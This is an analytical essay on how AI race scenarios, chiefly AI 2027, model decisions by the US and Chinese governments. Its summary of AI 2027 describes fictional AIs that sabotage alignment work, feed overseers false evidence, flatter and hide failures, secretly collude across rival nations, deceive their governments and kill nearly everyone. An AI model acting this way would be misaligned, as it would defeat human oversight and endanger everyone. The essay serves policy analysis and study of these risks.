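# How AI risk scenarios model the US and Chinese governments, and how those assumptions shape the races they predict

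## What is an AI race scenario, and where do governments enter it?

An AI race scenario is a detailed story of one possible future in which the United States and China compete to build the most powerful artificial intelligence. It is usually a dated sequence of events in which each step leads to the next. For example, a company trains a new system, a rival's spies steal it, and officials respond. A widely discussed scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues. Think tanks and government offices have written others. Much of the text concerns technology, but officials in Washington and Beijing make many of the choices that the ending depends on, so writers have to make assumptions about how those officials behave.

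Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Scenarios often move from AGI to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, and progress rapidly accelerates. Compute is the processing power available for training and running AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which a government can subsidise or refuse to export. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Espionage matters so much in these scenarios because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

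An AI is misaligned if it has goals other than those its developers meant to give it. Developers can write down the goals they want and train a model towards them, but *AI 2027* stresses that they have no reliable way to confirm that the training worked. Informed people can therefore disagree about whether a particular model is misaligned, and a government may have to act before they agree.

### Forecasts, recommendations and stress tests

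Authors write scenarios for at least three purposes, and a criticism that is fair to one kind can miss another entirely.

Some scenarios are forecasts, and others are recommendations. *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy and that it is not recommending anything. A critic of a forecast should argue that events would go differently. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, announced in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that its next large project would be a recommendation, in the form of a story of roughly how the US government ought to act as AI takes off. A critic of a recommendation should argue that governments couldn't follow it or that the result would be bad if they did, because it is only a weak objection that they probably won't.

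A scenario can also serve the more modest purpose of a stress test. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures against which officials can test their policies. It does not assess how likely each future is, and it leaves out UK government interventions so that departments can add their own. In the fifth future, "Take-Off", AI progress accelerates sharply and misaligned systems pose severe risks. This future can be unlikely and still be a useful test. It would fail as a test if it could not happen, or if planning for it would teach officials nothing.

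Readers can misunderstand a scenario even when its purpose is clearly stated, because a story has to pick one date and readers remember it. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog complained that the authors had told everyone there was a year left, or maybe two. An author replied that they had published probability distributions, and that his own median date for AGI had been 2028. At publication, 2027 was the group's most likely year, not its median.

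The categories also overlap. *AI 2027* has two endings, and its authors wrote the second because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome. It's hard to read that ending as a forecast in quite the same sense as the first. A stress test still rests on some judgement of plausibility, since its authors must decide which futures to leave out.

### Why a technical forecast needs a political model

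Those decisions about what to leave out can rest on assumptions about how governments behave. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, began with 25 parameters that could shape the course of AI and narrowed them to nine. Each was treated as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 possible combinations. Some parameters were technical, such as whether AI agents could make AI research and development at least three times faster. Others were political, such as whether Washington and Beijing had each launched a huge national project to outpace the other. The researchers then discarded combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, they ruled out an arms race without automated AI research because they thought AI would probably not become a national security priority without the gains from such automation.

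This is a substantial claim about states. A government might start an expensive race because it expects automated research to arrive, or because it wrongly believes that its rival already has it. The think tank's own definition of the rivalry requires large projects aimed at a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. A state can pursue that aim whether or not the technology works.

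The Government Office for Science, by contrast, treated global cooperation as an uncertainty separate from AI capability. Two of its five futures share the same technical trajectory, in which AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks by 2030. In one, international standards keep AI systems mostly secure. In the other, cooperation is weaker, workers lose jobs on a large scale and most of the profits go overseas. The two futures also differ in ways other than politics between states, but a reader could not predict which to expect from AI capability alone.

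Political assumptions can change the outcome of a scenario even when the technical facts stay the same. Suppose an American company has a model that does most of the company's research, and some engineers suspect that the model is misaligned. If the chief executive alone decides what happens next, the company may well carry on. The president might stop it, but only if somebody tells him about the suspicion. Even if he is told, a president who wants supremacy over China may accept the risk, while one who mainly wants to avoid Chinese supremacy might prefer that both countries stop. For that to happen, he would have to believe the engineers over the chief executive, and the Chinese government would have to believe him.

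Four questions come out of this case, and they apply to any race scenario:

1. Who decides? The answer may be a company, a head of government, an agency or some combination, and it includes who can overrule whom.
2. What do they know? Officials may learn of a new capability late, or only through the company that built it.
3. What do they want? A state may seek dominance for its own sake, or it may seek only to avoid being dominated.
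4. Whom do they believe? Evidence changes a decision only if the people deciding accept its source.

Authors often answer the first question without noticing. Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that every concrete scenario contains an unstated assumption about who has the authority to decide, and that many fail because nobody in the real world has the authority the story requires.

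The fourth question is about "government trust", a term that covers several relationships. Trust between governments matters when one state promises to slow down and the other must decide whether to believe it. Trust between a government and its AI companies matters when officials rely on a developer's account of its own model, as they do in *AI 2027* when the leading company assures the US government that its system will refuse malicious requests. Trust between citizens and their government matters when leaders ask the public to accept a pause that would hurt the economy, or to believe a warning that the public can't check. One kind of trust can exist without the others. For example, a president might accept an American company's assurances and dismiss identical ones from the Chinese government, while many voters believe neither.

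### One actor or many

A sentence such as "China decides to steal the weights" treats a state as a unitary actor, with one mind and one set of goals. This shorthand is hard to avoid when writing about international affairs. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, by the political scientist Graham Allison (1968), is the classic examination of what it leaves out. Allison compared foreign policy to a chess game watched on a screen that shows only the moves. The viewer assumes at first that a single player is trying to win. After enough games, the viewer might suspect that several organisations each move their own pieces by routine, or that several players with different aims bargain over every move.

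Allison turned these possibilities into three models and applied each to President Kennedy's decision to blockade Cuba in October 1962, after a US spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites there.

In Model I, the rational actor model, a nation has one set of goals and picks the option that serves them best. On this account, the blockade was sensible because it was firmer than a protest, less dangerous than an attack, and left the Soviet leader, Khrushchev, room to turn his ships around.

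Model II focuses on organisational routine. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured a small, precise air strike. The Air Force gave them a plan for a massive one, with as many as 500 sorties, and said it could not guarantee that a precise strike would destroy every missile. Its planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and assumed that only extensive bombing would destroy them. Civilian experts later found that moving the missiles would take six days, but the blockade had already begun. On Allison's account, the Air Force's standard way of estimating had deprived the president of an option.

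Model III focuses on bargaining among officials who each have a post and a reputation to protect. Kennedy's team had backed the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba the year before, and Republicans had declared Cuba the dominant issue of the coming congressional elections. Doing nothing about the missiles might have been defensible as strategy, but it would have badly hurt the officials making the decision.

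In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the historian Barton Bernstein reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's paper. He argued that it did not explain the crisis and left some of the original's conceptual problems unfixed. Whatever their merits as history, the models are still useful for spotting assumptions.

Allison's three models suggest different predictions about AI races. Under Model I, a state is expected to race less if the disadvantages of racing grow. Model II implies that what a government's agencies do today best predicts what it will do tomorrow, so an office that administers export controls will probably respond to a new AI threat with more export controls. Under Model III, the outcome may be one that no official wanted. Allison called the assumption that a state acts as a single actor fruitful for many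 purposes. It is most misleading where the three models' predictions differ. Scenarios don't always rely on this assumption. In *AI 2027*, hawks within the Chinese Communist Party press a reluctant leader to act.

### The case for concrete stories, and the trouble with vivid ones

Scenarios need many assumptions, but the AI Futures Project uses them to test policy proposals, a practice it calls scenario scrutiny. A writer takes a proposal and tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. The group argues that many proposals fail this test. One of its examples is "Beat China to AGI." The slogan doesn't specify what the United States would do if it won by a year, so the writer has to decide whether it would spend that year sabotaging Chinese computers, seeking a global ban, selling China access, or just enjoying the economic growth.

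The group found a gap in its own plans this way. In a draft, it had the United States and China agree to pause AI development, then realised that a robust agreement would need verification, a way for each side to check on the other, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. The group revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop that technology, and changed its actual policy priorities to match.

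The AI Futures Project also tests whether the world in the story is "in equilibrium", with every actor already doing what best serves its interests given what the others are doing. This is very close to Allison's Model I. A commenter objected to treating nations as rational actors unless their record supports it, citing tariffs and incoherent export controls under President Trump. An author replied that the test is only a sanity check. It counts against a plan if the plan works only when a major power acts against its incentives, but a good argument that the power will do so can answer the objection. That seems right for a recommendation, but it is less reassuring for a forecast, because an author who keeps correcting governments towards rational behaviour may remove the mistakes that would decide the outcome.

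The standard objection to scenarios is that each added detail makes the story less likely to come true as written. If a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Yet readers tend to find a story more likely when it has more detail. In July 1982, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the average answer (a geometric mean) was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and the average was 0.47%. The second event cannot be more probable than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first.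 *Burdensome Details*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies the finding to futurism and warns of "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories".

The experiment also has a more charitable reading. Each forecaster saw only one version, and the mention of Poland may have alerted the second group to a real route to a break that the first group had overlooked. In that case, the detail was useful information. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main tool for judging how probable it is.

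They also pointed to a bias relevant to races. Stories favour outcomes that follow from a chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many separate, individually unlikely ways. An arms race fits easily into such a chain. A race could fizzle out because of stalled research, a change of leader, a financial crash or many other mundane causes, none of which would sustain a story alone.

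The AI Futures Project acknowledges that writing a story in great detail can lead its author to overestimate how likely it is, and names anchoring on one scenario as perhaps the biggest risk of writing scenarios. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) similarly warns that planners are more likely to anchor on a first estimate when they work from a single scenario. The AI Futures Project's remedy is to write many scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points, and to prefer policies that would work in most of them.

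A critic who multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's steps and gets a tiny number has shown only that events are very unlikely to unfold exactly as told, which the scenario's authors would readily grant. The United States and China could arrive at a race by many other routes. The broader prediction of a race depends on what those routes have in common, including what scenario authors assume about the two governments.

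## What do the two governments do in AI 2027, and which assumptions drive the outcome?

*AI 2027* follows two fictional companies: OpenBrain, which leads the American race to AGI, and DeepCent, its main Chinese rival. OpenBrain builds a series of models called Agent-1 to Agent-5, each of which speeds up the research behind the next. *AI 2027* expresses this speedup as a multiplier, where 3 means that the company makes as much algorithmic progress (progress from better methods rather than more compute) in one month as it would in three months without AI. The multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to about 50 by September 2027.

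AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using a model that may be misaligned. In one ending an AI kills almost everyone, and in the other the United States ends up effectively controlling a world government. Yet the two governments treat each other in much the same way in both endings.

### From mid-2026 to August 2027

China makes the first major government decision. In mid-2026, it holds about 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute, and DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party is suspicious of software companies and would rather invest in manufacturing, but hawks in the Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race. He starts to nationalise Chinese AI research. Companies begin sharing their findings, the best researchers gradually join a collective led by DeepCent, and over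 80% of new chips go to a secure site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

Chinese intelligence agencies also plan to steal OpenBrain's model weights. They may get only one chance, since OpenBrain would notice the theft and tighten its security. Party leaders could take Agent-1 now, but they decide to wait for a better model, even though it may be harder to steal.

In February 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government because the executive branch is almost the only body that could stop the company. AI 2027 explains in a note that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. About 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do, and China has spies in the project. Only five of the officials come from the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that specialises in the risks of AI.

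Defence officials care most about Agent-2's hacking ability. A staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. The president defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who argue that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He just adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense.

These come too late to stop Chinese operatives from copying Agent-2's weights in under two hours with an insider's credentials. The US president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little immediate damage because 40% of China's AI compute now sits at the Tianwan site, which has no outside connections. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

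The theft also changes who works at OpenBrain. By May, everyone who works on its models needs a security clearance, and the company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, fearing they'd become whistleblowers. Those employees are the most likely to contradict the company's account of its models.

In August, the White House realizes an intelligence explosion is under way. The president wonders whether the AIs are entirely on America's side, and OpenBrain assures him they are fully obedient. Officials believe they must keep developing more capable AI or lose catastrophically to China. They tighten chip export controls and wiretap OpenBrain's employees, which exposes the last Chinese spy.

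They also draw up contingency plans. One plan would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to take the datacentres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. Another would have the Pentagon attack Chinese datacentres. A smaller group plans for an AI that goes rogue, but even here the intelligence agencies worry mainly that such an AI would ally with a foreign adversary.

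In AI 2027, diplomats consider what an arms control treaty might look like, but the US government prefers to try to increase its lead. China wants a treaty because it has only 10% of world compute, against 70% for all American companies combined, and DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. In August 2027, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress at 25 times the ordinary rate, so a two-month lead amounts to about four years of ordinary progress.

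China's overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere. *AI 2027* covers this in one sentence and omits what China offers and who in Washington turns it down. The scenario describes the theft down to the number of servers involved, so this is surprisingly little detail about a decision that could have ended the race.

### The leaked memo and the vote

OpenBrain's next model, Agent-4, is misaligned and secretly works against the company. In September, researchers find signs of this. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment research, as though it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover during unrelated tasks. But the probes are prone to false alarms, and all the evidence is circumstantial. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. The company's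 leaders are open to this but hesitate because DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, with India, Israel, Russia and China joining in. The White House is worried about misalignment, job losses and OpenBrain's growing power. It expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs off after employees protest.

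The concerned researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead, unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a last-minute treaty. They call both options extreme and unlikely. A treaty looks unlikely partly because Washington has shown no interest in one, even though China made overtures two months earlier and has just joined the calls for a pause.

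The chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and monitoring while the company carries on at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The AI Futures Project notes in its summary that the company leaders and senior defence officials who make this choice stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. The decision is closer to Allison's third model, in which officials protect their own positions, than to a calculation of the national interest.

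### The race ending

Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 then supplies the committee with evidence that it is trustworthy. By November 2027, DeepCent is three months behind. The General Secretary understands that the United States could soon use AI to bring about regime change in China, and Chinese safety researchers have presented a case for misalignment that frightens him. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause development. Most of the American public supports negotiations. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he nods.

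In 2028, the AIs on both sides persuade their militaries that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and both countries build robot armies. They make peace in 2029 by agreeing to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It serves the two misaligned AIs that proposed it, although the humans think it will serve both nations. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

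### The slowdown ending

In the other branch, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fears. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in outside researchers, who question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and get enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain replaces it with Safer-1, which reasons in English that humans can read but is less capable, with a multiplier of 20 compared with Agent-4's 70.

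DeepCent is catching up, so in November the president carries out a version of the August plan. He uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders cooperate in return for concessions, including a place in the merged project.

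By December, the two countries have models of similar ability, but OpenBrain has five times as much compute as DeepCent. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a halt to AI development, a joint international project and an international regulator, but they reach no agreement because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes that available technology can guarantee the other's honesty. The United States responds with tighter export controls.

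Two months later, a successor called Safer-3 sets out three strategies for the president: hold back, race hard enough to defeat China, or make a compromise that gives each side most of what it wants. After consulting his advisers and the committee, the president chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose."

In June 2028, American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that China's newest model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned. They offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. Chinese leaders suspect a ruse and refuse. The Americans then propose tests that China can run in its own datacentres. China's older models build and run them, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. When the Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, the discussion breaks down.

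In July, DeepCent-2 secretly tells the American model, Safer-4, that it doesn't care about China and would like to make a deal. Under the deal, Safer-4 would get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 would get the rest. The AIs also draft a public peace treaty as a decoy, with an enforcement mechanism that will secretly enforce their deal. Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Both governments sign the treaty. In 2030, China's AI systems help overthrow the Communist Party.

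This is the more hopeful ending, but the Chinese government was right to fear an American trick. Americans may also lose control of their own future, because *AI 2027* leaves open whether the Oversight Committee returns its power to democratic institutions or keeps it permanently.

### What each decision assumes

For each main decision, the table shows who decides, what they know, what they want and whom they trust. AI 2027 doesn't always state a motive or say whom an official trusts, so the last two columns include some inference.

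| Decision | Who decides | What they know | Motive | Whom they trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026: China centralises AI research | General Secretary | DeepCent is six months behind and short of compute | Avoid falling further behind | Party hawks |
| February 2027: US leaves OpenBrain in private hands | President | OpenBrain's presentation of Agent-2 | Protect a successful industry | Advisers from the tech industry |
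| February 2027: China steals Agent-2 | Party leaders | Reports from spies inside OpenBrain | Catch up | Their intelligence agencies |
| February 2027: US launches cyberattacks | President | Signs that a state carried out the theft | Retaliate and slow DeepCent | OpenBrain, which reports the theft |
| August 2027: US prefers a larger lead to a treaty | White House | AI now does most of OpenBrain's research | Avoid a catastrophic loss to China | OpenBrain, which vouches for its models |
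| August 2027: China seeks arms control | Chinese leaders | America's plans for Agent-4, and their own lack of compute | Avoid losing the race | Their spies |
| October 2027 (race): committee keeps Agent-4 | Company leaders and officials | Circumstantial signs of misalignment; DeepCent two months behind | Keep the lead, and perhaps their own power | Executives and less worried researchers |
| November 2027 (race): US refuses concessions | President | DeepCent is now three months behind | Win | OpenBrain's leaders |
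| October 2027 (slowdown): committee slows down | Company leaders and officials | The same signs and the same gap | Calm the public and avoid an AI takeover | The safety team |
| November 2027 (slowdown): US merges its AI projects | President, with the companies' leaders | DeepCent is catching up | Protect the lead | OpenBrain |
| December 2027 (slowdown): no treaty | Both governments | Models are about equal; OpenBrain has more compute | Avoid appearing to give in | Neither their rival nor the means of verification |
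| February 2028 (slowdown): US tries to win outright | President | Three strategies from Safer-3 | Defeat China | His advisers and the committee |
| June 2028 (slowdown): China rejects the US warning | Chinese leaders | The US claim and the results of their own tests | Keep their weights from a rival | Their own AIs |
| July 2028 (slowdown): both sign a treaty | Both governments | The White House knows the real terms, but Beijing doesn't | Avoid war | Their own AIs |

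Until the whistleblower comes forward, the president hears about OpenBrain's models mostly from OpenBrain and from advisers who share its outlook, so he can't easily discover that the company is wrong. Trust between the two governments hardly features. Neither government acts on the other's word in any row of the table, and they reach a treaty only once each has an AI that recommends it.

### Changing one assumption at a time

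One way to find out which assumptions matter most is to change one and leave the rest of the story alone.

If Washington accepted China's overture in August 2027, that could change the ending more than anything else, because OpenBrain hasn't yet finished Agent-4. Agent-3 flatters people and hides its failures, but it isn't plotting against anyone. If a pause held, neither country would build the models that later take over.

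The pause would need verification, and according to AI 2027, the easiest agreement to check would be one in which both countries turn off their AI chips and admit inspectors. AI 2027 predicts that each side would hide a few clusters anyway, and estimates that a cluster with 5% of the earlier compute could do research about 5% as fast. OpenBrain's research speed multiplier would then fall from 25 to about 1.25, and DeepCent's from 10 to about 0.5. Even a pause with some cheating would therefore bring research back to roughly its ordinary human pace. That might give the two countries years of extra time, though AI 2027 warns that a long pause would favour whichever side was better at smuggling and spying.

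Accepting China's concessions in November would do less. By then Agent-5 is running inside OpenBrain and shaping the evidence the committee sees. A treaty that only banned new models would leave it in place. AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control, so a November treaty would have to lead quickly to Agent-5's shutdown.

AI 2027's slowdown ending roughly shows what happens if the committee believes the memo. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead of 6–4 to continue, so two members changing their votes changes the outcome from human extinction to survival. The committee has no better evidence when it votes in this ending. Proof that Agent-4 is misaligned comes later, because the slowdown gives researchers time to question it. The members therefore only need to think that the risk justifies a delay, even if they aren't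 convinced that the model is misaligned.

The vote isn't enough by itself, either, because Safer-2 has to be aligned. AI 2027 acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. The change does almost nothing for relations with China. The president still chooses victory over compromise, and the countries still come close to war.

If the theft failed, the ending might hardly change. DeepCent would probably be further behind in October, which would weaken the main argument for keeping Agent-4. The AI Futures Project says the theft worsens competitive pressure by cutting America's lead. But the theft also prompts the government to get more involved with OpenBrain. Without it, officials might be less able to intervene, and Agent-4 would be just as misaligned.

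The scenario also gives reason to doubt that a bigger lead would help. In October, the committee hears that America can't slow down because its lead is only two months. In November, when the lead has grown to three months, OpenBrain's leaders treat the larger lead as a reason to keep going. Both a narrow lead and a growing one serve as reasons to race, so the size of the lead matters less to the decision than the American preference for winning and the government's reliance on OpenBrain to tell it whether winning is safe.

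Changing one decision while holding the others fixed can understate how much would change if the government had different aims, because the assumptions aren't independent. A White House willing to accept a treaty in August would probably have appointed different people to the committee in October, and might have taken the memo more seriously.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by Steven Veld, varies the scenario by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors that are only one month behind at the start of 2027. This would change the argument over the memo, because stopping Agent-4 would let another American company take the lead before China could. A president who wanted to slow down would have to restrain three companies at once, but he has legal authority over all of them, which he lacks over DeepCent.

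### How far the authors have tested these assumptions

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, structured games where people play governments and companies and choose their moves as events unfold. It also draws on feedback from over 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and technical work. Its authors wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again.

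This is a serious effort to find out what officials might do, but *AI 2027* doesn't tally the players' choices, so a reader can't tell whether most groups refused a treaty or only some did. The authors wrote the race ending as what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they looked for the most likely route from the same branch point to an outcome in which humans stay in control, so they chose its government decisions partly to reach that outcome.

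AI 2027 does not recommend either ending. It considers slowing down the better choice at the branch point, but it doesn't endorse many of the other decisions in either branch. It also considers its forecast much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, when it says AI progress could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than in the story. Nearly every decision in the table falls in the later period.

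In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was running at roughly 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, but they considered that a worse guide. These results are evidence about the scenario's technical forecast but not about its predictions for governments, because the first major government decision in the story comes in mid-2026.

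With the slower pace, some of the decisions that the story gives to one president could fall to the next, who would have different advisers and perhaps a different view of China. At 65% of the original speed, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, before adjusting for an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and research staff. The United States will inaugurate a new president in January 2029.

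## How do other scenarios and exercises portray Washington and Beijing?

In *AI 2027*, the leading American AI company remains privately owned, although the government supervises it more closely as the danger grows. Other authors give Washington a much larger role or a smaller one, and some doubt that Beijing is racing at all.

### Two cases for a large American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027 and that automated AI research would soon turn it into superintelligence. He predicted the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

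He didn't think Washington would plan this far ahead. He compared it to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments that had done little in February 2020 shut down whole countries in March. He expected AI to eventually become so obviously powerful that officials could no longer leave it to a start-up. They wouldn't necessarily nationalise the companies, which might instead work for the Pentagon much as Lockheed Martin does, or enter a joint venture with the government. Their researchers would move to a secure site.

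Aschenbrenner saw China as the reason for urgency. He assumed that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that Beijing would make an all-out effort to build it once it understood this. He thought China could catch up by stealing poorly guarded American secrets and by building power stations and datacentres faster than the United States. He wanted an American lead of a year or two, because a lead of a month or two would leave no time to fix safety problems. Once the lead was beyond doubt, he thought Washington could offer Beijing a share of the peaceful benefits in return for restraint.

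The essay is part forecast and part recommendation, and the forecast could come true without the benefits he hoped for. Officials might take over the AI companies for the reasons he gives, then use their lead to speed up development. His plan needs a government that wants to win badly enough to build a large lead but is willing to give up some of it for safety or a settlement. He had recently founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he had a financial stake in the technology.

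*2028*, a May 2026 essay by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, makes a similar case for a large lead without a government takeover. It describes two versions of 2028 that differ because of what US policymakers do before then.

In the version Anthropic hopes for, officials crack down on chip smuggling, stop Chinese developers from using restricted chips in foreign datacentres, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. They also act against distillation attacks, in which a developer uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of a rival's model and copy its abilities. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. When American companies make a breakthrough in 2028, China doesn't have a comparable one until 2029 or 2030.

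In the version Anthropic fears, officials leave the loopholes open or loosen the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster across its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba datacentres running on older Chinese chips spread through poorer countries. China can spare these chips because it meets its needs at home with American chips that are licensed, smuggled or rented abroad.

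In both versions of Anthropic's scenario, the main danger is the Chinese Communist Party. Authoritarian governments have always been limited by their need for people to carry out surveillance and repression, and Anthropic warns that powerful AI could remove that limit. Neither version includes a misaligned AI. Anthropic expects close competition to weaken safety, because companies will feel pressure to release models without careful testing and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they are most likely to be productive when the United States is far ahead.

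Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. It expects a continuing contest in which a country could build the best models and still lose ground, for example by adopting them too slowly. This rivalry is less drastic than Aschenbrenner's, in which whoever gets to superintelligence can dictate terms.

The essay gives Washington nearly all the choices. Beijing smuggles, rents and copies as much as American policy allows, but it never responds to tighter controls with a threat or an offer. The essay also leaves out the possibility that Washington tightens the controls and China catches up anyway, and the possibility that Washington leaves the loopholes open and still keeps a wide lead.

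Anthropic does argue against the possibility that China catches up despite the controls. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also argues that better algorithms can't make up for missing chips, because finding them takes many experiments, which need chips too. These are good reasons to expect the controls to hurt China, but weaker support for a lead of 12 to 24 months. The essay puts the current lead at "at least several months" and blames China's loopholes for keeping it that small, but it doesn't estimate how many months each loophole takes off the lead.

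Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies the essay supports, which the essay doesn't discuss. The company sells access to its models, while Chinese developers sell cheaper ones or give the weights away. Tighter chip controls would hold those competitors back, a ban on distillation would protect Anthropic's own products, and the export drive would bring American AI companies more customers. In the essay's preferred scenario for 2028, Chinese companies compete for customers abroad only in a narrow group of autocracies. This interest doesn't refute the argument, since a policy can be good for both a company and the public, but it is a reason to look for independent support, particularly for the claims about how much the controls can achieve.

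### Futures built from variables

Some authors choose a few uncertainties and describe the world under each combination, rather than arguing for one path. *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), by RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, uses this approach to present policymakers with eight scenarios, with names such as "Cold War 2", "The New '90s" and "The Corked Bottle".

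RAND examines how AGI could lead to good or bad geopolitical results for the United States, mainly by varying whether a few actors or many develop and own it, along with several other assumptions. Ownership matters for an AI race because it affects whether a government can keep a promise to stop. A government can agree to stop and then do so if one national project holds all of the country's advanced AI, but if a dozen companies have it, the government has to control all of them before its promise is credible. Two governments might therefore reach a deal when ownership is concentrated and fail when it is spread out, even if they want the same things in both cases.

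RAND sorts its eight futures by how well the United States does, which is reasonable for an American audience. A Chinese analyst would presumably rank many of them in the opposite order. The exercise can show Washington what to prepare for, but Beijing might take large risks to prevent a future that is good for the United States.

In the *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) treat whether China is racing for the frontier as one of three open questions. The other two are whether AI leads to superintelligence or to more gradual gains, and whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs. With two possible answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman argue that every confident AI policy relies on an unstated assumption about which one we are in. For example, people who want to put everything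 into frontier research are assuming that breakthroughs will build on each other and be hard to copy.

In the two worlds where superintelligence is possible and hard to copy, the best US policy depends heavily on whether China is racing. If it is, a lead could be permanent, so Washington has strong reasons to guard its secrets, restrict chips and hurry, and each month of safety testing gives China time to catch up. If China is instead putting its money into factory robots and cheap applications, the United States has time for that testing. A crash programme would gain little and might persuade Beijing to start one of its own. Washington would do better to keep China uninterested in racing, and to worry about whether American businesses are adopting AI as quickly as Chinese ones.

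American officials don't know whether China is racing, so they have to weigh two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that China is racing, *L* the loss if the United States holds back while China races, and *C* the loss if the United States races while China doesn't. On these terms alone, racing is the better choice when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If losing to China would be nine times as bad as running a needless race, Washington should race if the chance that China is racing is more than 10%. If a needless race could end with a misaligned AI taking over, the two losses might be about equal, which would raise the threshold to about 50%.

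The formula makes racing look better than it should, because it leaves out the harm from a race that both countries are running. It also treats *p* as fixed, when an American crash programme might well raise it. Still, it shows how two advisers who agree on the evidence about China can give opposite advice, since they may disagree about how bad a needless race would be.

Sullivan and Feldman want Washington to choose policies that hold up across several possible worlds rather than look for the right prediction. According to Observatorio Global's summary of their essay, officials should pick a most likely case and then test their policies against more dangerous ones. This is sensible, but Washington can't hedge every choice. Although it can fund both frontier research and wider adoption, it can't start a crash programme without alarming Beijing.

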